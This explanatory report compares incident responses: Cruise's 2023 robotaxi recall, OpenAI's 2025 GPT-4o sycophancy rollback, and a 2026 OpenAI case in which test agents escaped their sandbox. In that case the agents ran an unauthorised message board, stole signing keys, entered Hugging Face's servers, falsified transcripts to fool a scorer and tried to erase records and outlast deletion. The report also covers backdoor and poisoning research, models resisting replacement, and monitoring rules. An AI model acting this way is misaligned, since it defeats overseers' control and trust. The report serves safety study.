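On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided that the evidence did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept running with the same collision software for another three weeks.

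Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) later estimated that the fault might recur, in a collision with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so in another five million the company could expect between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions. That is rare, as Vogt had said, but he made his decision without the estimate, which took about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations.

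On 24 October, California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced the immediate suspension of two Cruise permits, one for carrying the public and one for driverless testing. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It set no end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but its driverless cars had to stay off the road in the meantime, and police could impound any that drove under a suspended permit. Cruise could still test with a safety driver in the car.

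The order had no force in Arizona or Texas, where Cruise also operated. On 26 October the company paused its driverless cars there too, citing the DMV's decision, public trust and the new risk estimate. A week later it filed the recall, which covered 950 units of the driving software. Cruise or GM owned every vehicle, and NHTSA recorded that Cruise sent the new version over the air to the cars it was testing with safety drivers. The driverless cars were to receive it before they returned to service. According to Cruise, a car with the update would have stayed where it was after hitting the woman.

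A reset would have been a poor remedy. The recall covered software produced from 26 October 2021 onwards, so the fault had been there for two years. Restoring software from before that date would have discarded two years of improvements, and the older version might not have handled such a collision any better. Cruise instead changed only the subsystem that chose what to do after a crash. Distributing the correction was comparatively easy because Cruise controlled every car and had a working connection to it, whereas the VPNFilter investigators had to reach half a million routers through their owners.

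| Who | Power over the fleet | How they used it | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's executives | Ground cars anywhere; change the software | Refused on 3 October, paused on 26 October, then filed the recall | Lost driverless service everywhere |
| DMV | Permit driverless operation in California | Suspended both driverless permits on 24 October | No authority in other states |
| CPUC | Permit paid rides in California; seek penalties | Ordered Cruise in December to explain what it had withheld | Relied on Cruise for the video |
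| NHTSA | Investigate defects and oversee recalls nationwide | Opened an investigation on 16 October | Took 15 months to close it |
| GM | Fund the company | Cut spending, then withdrew | Gave up its robotaxi business |

San Francisco had not issued a permit that it could withdraw, although the cars affected its streets and fire crews. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the San Francisco City Attorney welcomed the DMV's decision and again asked the CPUC to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion.

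### Penalties and GM's withdrawal

Cruise's three penalties were small, totaling about $2.1 million. In January 2024 it offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle a case that could have cost it $1.5 million, Fortune (2024) reported. Cruise and the CPUC settled that June for $112,500. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission makes Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, which the firm had described as provisional, harder to rely on.

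Losing the service did Cruise far more harm. Vogt resigned, eleven employees who had been involved in the briefings left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. By the following January, GM was already slashing its spending on Cruise, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise resumed driving with safety drivers on 14 May 2024, but in December GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. GM had spent more than $10 billion on the business since 2016. The crash had set Cruise back more than a year against its competitors, but GM might have withdrawn anyway.

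NHTSA closed the federal investigation on 14 January 2025, partly because of the recall and partly because none of Cruise's driving systems remained on public roads (*ODI Resume*, 2025). It had examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved collisions, three of them with injuries, and in all five the car had taken evasive action. The recall dealt with what a car did after a collision, so those figures provide little evidence about whether the fix worked. Cruise closed before anyone could test the fix in regular driverless service.

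### When stopping is the danger

The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop for when it can't safely continue. Koopman pointed out that the name is misleading, because such a stop isn't necessarily the least risky option in the circumstances. A car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance or surprise the driver behind, and one that pulls over may drive over somebody on the ground.

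Cruise ranked its responses to malfunctions in five levels. At the mildest level, a car finished its shift and went for maintenance. At the third it pulled over, at the fourth it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and at the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. The scheme is sensible as long as the car correctly detects its own condition and its surroundings. In this crash, the car misjudged the collision and responded as if it had to leave the lane.

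Cruise also had reason to keep lanes clear, because its stranded cars had blocked traffic and emergency crews before October, and the city had complained loudly. Koopman suspected that this pressure had encouraged the automatic pull-over. He recommended that cars wait briefly for a remote operator after any collision, even if this held up traffic. Braking is also risky. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* acknowledged that unexpected braking could lead a vehicle following closely to hit the car from behind. In August 2024, after a federal investigation into hard braking, Cruise recalled 1,194 units of older software (Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024)).

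Waiting for a human works less well when hundreds of cars need one at the same time. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote operator that it was safe to proceed. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that some cars stood waiting for an answer and added to the congestion. It suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

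After a single collision, it is worth waiting a minute or two to avoid dragging someone. In a power cut, the same rule can block junctions across a city, so a fleet needs either enough operators for the hour when the most cars need help or a way to move cars aside without them. Waymo's cars were in working order throughout and could leave once an operator answered or an employee took the wheel.

A destructive surge would have left each of those cars blocking the road until a tow truck could remove it. If 500 cars had burnt out and 50 trucks could each have cleared one an hour, the last junction would have reopened after ten hours, and the trucks would have had to get through the same jams to reach it. Passengers would have lost their voice link to the company, and cars on unlit streets might have lost their hazard lights.

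The danger is greater if the car is moving. At 19 mph it covers about 8.5 metres a second, and a surge that destroys its steering and brake computers may leave it rolling uncontrolled. In the October crash, a surge at the moment of impact could have disabled the brakes that stopped the car less than two seconds later. A surge at the end of that first stop would have prevented the dragging, but so would an ordinary command to stay stopped. No operator in Arizona could have sent either within a twentieth of a second, and an automatic trigger would have depended on the same software that mistook the impact for a side collision.

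The rescue also depended on the car working. Firefighters spoke to the remote operator through the car and asked the operator to keep it still while they used heavy equipment to lift it off the woman. If the car's electronics had been burnt out, the firefighters would have had no link to the operator and no easy way to tell whether the car could still move or whether its battery was damaged.

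## Returning a model to an earlier version: GPT-4o in 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind the company's chatbot ChatGPT, too agreeable. A reset suited this fault better than it suited Cruise's, because the fault was only a few days old and OpenAI still had the previous version. OpenAI also ran the model centrally, so it did not have to reach machines in thousands of homes.

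OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI had published a few days earlier.

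| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| 26–27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning all users to the previous version |
| About 24 hours later | Completed the return |

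The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before each conversation. OpenAI could change it without changing the model's weights, so it was a quick way to reduce the harm before the reset. The reset took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The reset could not undo advice the model had already given. Neither account estimates how many people followed such advice or what the episode cost.

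### What had changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

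An invented example shows how this can happen. A frank answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 6 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 7.6 to 5.8. If it counts for only 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.8, even though nobody told the model to flatter.

Several changes had combined to cause the fault, so OpenAI could not remove just one of them from the finished weights. It returned to the previous version and lost the update's improvements as well.

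### What the tests missed and who decided

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts try the model, checked it for safety and gave it to a small number of users. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The trial with users was also unlikely to reveal it, since the trial measured users' approval, which training had begun to reward too heavily.

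Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision, but wrote only that "we decided to launch" and named no person or committee. OpenAI also decided on its own to withdraw the update, and neither account mentions a regulator, whereas at Cruise the California DMV had acted first.

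OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure them exactly. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It had released this one without much notice because it expected little change.

The reset removed only what the update had added, and the previous version, though acceptable, was perhaps not free of sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and it was still testing fixes after the reset. In November 2025 the Swedish academic Olle Häggström still described GPT-4o's personality as sycophantic and servile (*On model weight preservation*).

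### When the flaw is older than the restore point

Users noticed the sycophancy within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations. A backdoor is much harder to notice. Someone implants this behaviour during training, and it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Operators may save dozens of checkpoints before anybody uses the trigger, and all of them may contain the backdoor.

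Safety training does not necessarily remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave normally until they met a trigger and then to pursue harmful aims. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the hidden behaviour could survive three standard remedies:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good responses;
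- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer;
- adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and then trains the model against it.

In some instances adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so the behaviour disappeared from the tests but remained in the weights. An operator who saved a checkpoint at that stage to restore later would have kept a model that passed its safety tests but still contained the flaw. The experiments show that such a flaw can persist, but not how often one arises by accident.

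An outsider can implant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which often come from public websites. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents this takes. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 such documents. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random word fragments. A successful attack made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

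The effect depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. A hundred were too few, but 250 reliably worked at every model size. Those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text did not dilute the effect.

If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the training data, a model checkpoint from 40% of the way through training has been trained on about 100 of them, which may be too few for a working backdoor. Restoring that checkpoint would discard 60% of the training. If the operators then continued with the same data, the model would train on the other 150 documents and acquire the backdoor again. Even retraining from scratch would reproduce the flaw unless someone had first found and removed the poisoned documents. A checkpoint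 is therefore much more useful if its owner has also kept a record of what data the model was trained on, and in what order.

Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model, taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. They had only three such comparisons and drew no general rule.

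The researchers also poisoned a later stage of training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The attack's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the poisoned model still refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one, so a routine check of a poisoned restore point would probably find nothing wrong.

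Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from early training survive realistic safety training, and they considered earlier findings inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived in models of up to 7 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more often in larger models, but they implanted theirs after the main training. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for a more elaborate behaviour, such as sabotage by an AI agent in particular circumstances.

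### Traits that pass from one model to another

Data that a faulty model produced can also bring the fault back after a successful reset. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model to love cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. When they trained a second model only on those numbers, it named cats as its favourite animal more often than before, although the data never mentioned cats.

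If the same thing happened in the warehouse, operators might restore Monday's weights and then train them on job records that the faulty model wrote on Wednesday. Those records could look ordinary and still pass on part of the fault.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was fragile. They generated 10,000 examples for each set of training data, discarded any that contained more than three-digit numbers and separators, and trained students with LoRA, a common low-cost method. LoRA leaves the original weights *W*₀ unchanged and adds a small correction, the adapter:

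*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are narrow tables of numbers. The rank *r* sets how complex a change the adapter can make, and *α* sets the strength of that change. For a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary training adjusts 16 million numbers, while training an adapter of rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

The trait transferred best at intermediate adapter ranks. In one experiment, the student mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 1% of answers at rank 2, about 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter. The trait never transferred for some animals, and no trait transferred in tests on the Llama 3.1 family of models.

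The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in half its answers did so under the prompt it had seen in training. It mentioned them in 13% of answers without a system prompt and in 20% under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. A tester who tried the model without its usual prompt might have concluded that the trait had hardly transferred. This is also a reason to be cautious about emergency changes to a system prompt, such as OpenAI's on that Sunday night, because a different prompt can suppress a behaviour that is still in the weights.

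These findings make accidental contamination less likely than the original experiments suggested, but do not exclude it. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service adjusts the weights, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Nief and colleagues' explanation applies there. Operators who reset a model can avoid the problem with little effort by setting aside whatever it produced after the fault began and testing the restored model under the prompt it will run with.

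An adapter also makes a reset easy. If the operators have stored it separately, they can remove it and recover the original weights exactly, but they lose everything else the adapter had learned.

### Removing one item and keeping the rest

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid that problem by removing one item from a trained model, such as a person's private data or a dangerous skill, and keeping everything else. The surest method is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted data, but this costs as much as the original training and works only if the developer can identify the data.

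Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights. The developer assembles one set of examples to forget and another to keep, and continues training so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

error on the examples to keep − *λ* × error on the examples to forget

The number *λ* sets how strongly the developer pushes the model to fail on the unwanted examples. A value that is too low leaves the unwanted knowledge in place, while one that is too high also damages related knowledge. For example, a model made to forget how to make one poison may also lose some of the chemistry that a pharmacist needs.

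A low score on the unwanted examples does not prove that the item is gone. The model may have learned only to avoid the answer, as some models in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments kept a behaviour but stopped showing it in tests. Those experiments used adversarial training, not unlearning, so they are only indirect evidence, but the danger is similar because both methods change the model's outputs on a chosen set of examples.

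Developers can test whether a model still holds information it was trained to forget by trying to teach it that information again. If, hypothetically, a model never trained on the information needs 1,000 examples to learn it and the treated model needs 20, much of it was still in the weights. Developers can also ask for the information in other languages or in unfamiliar wording. Backdoors are harder to remove because developers cannot write examples to forget without knowing the trigger or at least what it causes.

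Unlearning is therefore hard to rely on in an emergency. It produces a new model that needs testing like any other update, whereas a reset restores a known earlier set of weights, including any flaws.

### Withdrawing a model and deleting its weights

After a reset, the developer still has the faulty version and must decide whether to keep it. Withdrawing a model means no longer running it for users, and its owner can reverse this for as long as the weights exist. In August 2025, OpenAI retired GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but soon brought the older model back after a public outcry.

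Deletion is final once the last copy has gone. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised not to delete any model it had released publicly or used significantly within the company. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) pledged to keep their weights for at least as long as the company exists, and gave four reasons for softening the effects of retirement:

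- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers still have much to learn from older models.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason.

The research argument is the strongest of these for a model that has misbehaved. If somebody discovers a backdoor trigger two years later, investigators can test it on the stored weights to find which versions contained the backdoor. Without the weights, they have only logs of what the model did.

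Keeping weights is also cheap. Anthropic described preserving them as a low-cost step, but said that the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. *Model weight preservation*, a blog essay, reports three chatbots' estimates of the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all below $100 a year. Chatbots' guesses are poor evidence, but even a cost a hundred times higher would be trivial for a large developer.

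The same essay argues that preservation probably would not do much for a model's welfare. It compares weights to DNA. Keeping a person's DNA would not keep that person alive, even if someone later used it to create people with the same genes. If an AI system has interests, they might belong to a single running copy or conversation, and storing the weights would not continue either one. The essay still supports preservation as a good precedent, because it avoids an irreversible step while so much is uncertain.

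Withdrawing a model is open to criticism even when the developer preserves it. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (November 2026), Fiora Starlight objected to the way developers retire models, citing data that older Claude models express a strong aversion to being retired. Newer models express less aversion, which Starlight suspects may reflect harmful adaptation rather than contentment. The evidence is largely what models say about themselves, and Anthropic has cautioned that such answers can vary with the context of the interview.

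### The case for deleting a dangerous model

Häggström accepted most of Anthropic's reasons but rejected the first. He argued that people should not have built an AI if they must adopt a policy to avoid provoking it. He also raised a danger that Anthropic's announcement had not mentioned. A developer might discover, months after release, that a model was extremely capable at designing biological weapons or breaking into computers. The developer would then have to stop the model at once, and keeping the weights might be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out.

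In such a case storage costs hardly matter. If a stored copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen each year, and the theft would cause $10 billion of harm (both figures are invented), the expected loss is $10 million a year. Research on the stored model would have to be worth more than that to justify keeping it. Theft of an outdated chatbot that was merely too agreeable would do so little harm that the developer has little reason to delete it.

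Anthropic later qualified its promise in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. There it says it will keep the weights "except in extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete them, and will try to preserve them even if the company closes. It does not say whether a dangerous capability alone would count as an extreme case. The original commitment still had no such exception in October 2026. The blog essay argues that a promise with safety exceptions is more credible than an absolute one, because few people would believe that a company would keep a catastrophic model just because it had promised to.

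Anthropic has also gone beyond preserving the weights of one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It made no such promise for other models. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that retirement normally ends public access, while the company keeps the weights internally.

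A developer can also lock the weights away, as OpenAI did with some checkpoints in July 2026. One reader of Häggström's essay proposed keeping a dangerous model offline in a high-security facility, where researchers could study it until a fixed date for deletion. The developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key among several people, so that no single employee could run or steal the model. Destroying the key later would effectively delete the model, unless someone had kept an unencrypted copy.

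A developer that decides to delete a model must find every copy, including those on the servers that ran it, in backups and with business partners. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it can no longer delete every copy.

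## Stopping and rebuilding a network of AI agents: OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under test left their closed environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, OpenAI had to withdraw an unreleased research model, and nine days after the first containment measures it was still finding checkpoints of the model.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI rebuilt a server in early July, before it knew of the break-in, and responded on a much larger scale from 19 July. Most of the details come from OpenAI's August technical report, so they are the company's account of its own conduct. Times are in UTC.

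### The rebuild of 5–7 July

The agents installed software from a package server inside OpenAI's research environment. From May, agents in training also used this server to leave one another notes, which grew into an unauthorised message board. Agents had administrator access to the server from the evening of 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

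The activity continued for another week and overloaded the server late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than six hours after they opened a security incident. OpenAI had removed a credential that many agents shared and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

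At 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again. That afternoon they started a new message board.

The responders had treated the incident as an ordinary break-in, where fixing the security flaw keeps the intruder out. But OpenAI restarted the same kind of agents inside the repaired system and gave them the same test. The incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although the staff who investigated the June alert had seen the board.

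| Part of the system | After the rebuild |
|---|---|
| Server software and accounts | Replaced |
| Known weaknesses | Blocked |
| Shared credential | Removed from new work |
| Model weights | Unchanged |
| Tasks in the test | Unchanged |
| A server that many agents could reach | Still there |

### Whether the weights carried the habit

OpenAI reported that the agents behind the new board ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier board. If training had taught the model to look for such channels, replacing the server could not undo that. The warehouse would have the same problem if operators replaced a faulty map server but left the faulty weights on the robots.

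OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the model. The frequency of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious forms, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply. The agents also tried to probe the surrounding computer systems more often, and training had rewarded some of these attempts.

This is good evidence that the learned state contributed, but not that the weights were the only cause. The agents that left the first notes in May had no earlier board to learn from. The new board also used a different method from the old one, so the agents had to work out at least part of it from scratch. The rebuilt server still let agents notice traces of one another's activity.

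The test gave agents a reason to look for a way around it. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

A controlled experiment could separate these causes, but OpenAI did not report one. Researchers would run a checkpoint from before May and one from July on identical copies of the rebuilt server, with and without the unsolved tasks. If the July checkpoint started a board in 40 of 100 trials and the older one in 5, the difference would come from training. If both started one in 40 trials, the server and the tasks would be enough to explain the boards.

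Restoring a checkpoint from before May would have removed whatever the model had learned from the board, but the model could have learned it again in the next round of training. OpenAI would also have had to repair or remove the impossible tasks and stop agents from sharing a server. It could not have done either in the two days it allowed itself, so it restarted the evaluations too soon, whichever cause mattered most.

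### How a different model regained access on 19 July

On 13 July agents stole the key that the package server used to sign administrator credentials. The server trusted any credential with a valid signature, so anyone with the key could make a new credential whenever an old one stopped working. Deleting accounts could not keep the agents out until someone replaced the key.

The agents left key material, and code for using it, in the server's cache, a store of files kept for quick reuse. Anyone on the network could read that part of the cache without logging in. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test found the material and regained administrator access. That model came from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra but had different late-stage training.

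Resetting the first model would not have prevented this, because what its agents had discovered was already in a file that any other model could read. In the terms of the warehouse example, the cache had become a shared store of memories. Operators who reset a model must therefore also search everywhere it could have written and replace any keys it might have seen.

Some of those places belong to other people. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes an earlier episode in which agents linked to OpenAI posted notes on an outside website. Some of the notes were about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. On 19 June one agent noted that the site's administrator seemed to be deleting pages in alphabetical order. An agent also made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

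### The response from 19 July

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | Received an alert about unusual activity on the package server |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Ended six groups of programs that models had started, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created |
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound network access and linked the activity to Hugging Face |
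| By 23 July | Reported all work with the research model's family shut down, and locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family |

OpenAI had begun to rebuild much more than it had in early July. It restored the machines it knew were compromised from clean copies and started to replace the whole affected cluster, along with its database and storage. It later removed the package server from this research environment. OpenAI does not say whether responders copied the machines' volatile memory before restoring them.

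A derivative is a model that developers make from an earlier one, for example by training it further. It can inherit unwanted behaviour through the weights, so halting only the original would have left derivatives running with the same behaviour.

The checkpoint found on 29 July had received little traffic, which probably explains why responders overlooked it. Searching for heavy use finds active copies but misses idle ones, which can start work at any time. To find idle copies, a developer needs a complete list of its checkpoints and where it stores them, preferably before an emergency.

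OpenAI kept the model's weights but isolated them. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

A destructive surge would have been nearly useless here. Part of the research environment ran in a public cloud, where another company owns the hardware. Burning out the servers would have left intact the checkpoints in storage, the stolen credentials and the files that agents had placed with outside services. It would also have erased some of the records that linked the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI made that link on 20 July after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation.

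The response still caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays", though the company gave no figure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also suspended research work in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload before deciding whether it could resume. On 18 August, a significant number were still waiting to resume. Because the hardware had not been destroyed, the computers were available for other work as soon as somebody approved it.

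### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

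In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

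The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had mostly been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the test's solutions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported in July. The agents already had a way to generate the right answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. A developer who believed the earlier explanation would have hidden the answers better, which would have done little to stop agents that could already generate them.

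About 7% of the transcripts were false in places. Agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". An automated search found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts but missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher. Every falsification the team found was a small, obvious test, though more careful ones would have been harder to find. The agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, not people.

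OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the transcripts they were given contained outputs that agents had altered. Both statements could be true if the machine returned something false and the log recorded it accurately. Whether or not that happened, investigators should compare transcripts with records made outside the agent's reach, such as network logs.

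Resets had also damaged the evidence. Each agent worked in a container, a sealed-off software environment, and when a container reset, the latest part of the agent's transcript disappeared. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly for this reason. Some agents had tried to trigger a reset to erase a record that might disqualify them. They would have lost their recent memory as well, but their notes on the message board would have remained. The team saw no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July, though a successful reset would have erased some of the evidence that it had happened.

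To estimate how much was missing, the researchers chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had regained administrator access, so the researchers could not rule out deletions or edits, though they thought them unlikely.

The three researchers had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The agents made errors that the researchers sometimes caught late. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked samples by hand but often had to trust its summaries.

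OpenAI set further limits. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report, so the inquiry was not fully independent. The researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They stood by their findings, but admitted that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

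The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's response, so the team did not assess the two rebuilds or the re-entry of 19 July. OpenAI had hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, so CrowdStrike was not independent of OpenAI.

### Why investigators want to run the model

METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need, and The Decoder summarised the proposal. The table compares that proposal with what the team received.

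| What METR asked for | What the team received |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing; the origins in training were out of scope |

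OpenAI told the team that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This left unanswered one of METR's main questions, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A transcript shows only what an agent did in one run, so somebody would have to run the model again, changing one condition at a time, to learn what it would have done with a solvable task, a different instruction or no message board.

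OpenAI's work shows the value of such experiments. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. Attacks could become more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with ChatGPT's public system prompt and surrounding software. Nobody could have learned this from the July transcripts, because those agents had all run without the public safeguards.

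Rare behaviour takes many runs to measure. If an agent attacks a server in 1% of runs, investigators need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. If a new safeguard reduces the rate to 0.01%, they need about 30,000. They also need the original tasks and a copy of the server, since the behaviour depended on both.

Deleting the weights would have made these experiments permanently impossible. Researchers might test a similar model instead, but if it behaved well, they wouldn't know whether the safeguard or the difference between the models was responsible.

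OpenAI can reverse the encryption, but while nobody is allowed to run the model, investigators learn no more from the weights than if the company had deleted them. The sensible next step would be to let a few investigators run the model under a fixed plan, on machines with no outside connection.

OpenAI took similar steps that year with another model, built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company paused access, built tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It needed a working model to find out whether the changes had helped.

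### The 30-minute rule

By 18 August OpenAI had a new rule for stopping research work. Automated monitors examine a model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

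On 27 June the on-call staff knew the activity was real but saw no need to stop. The new rule would have required a pause for a violation of this kind, even if staff had still been unsure whether it was real.

This is reasonable because a pause is cheap to reverse. Suppose pausing a run costs $200,000 and would prevent $20 million of harm if the fault is real. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 1%.

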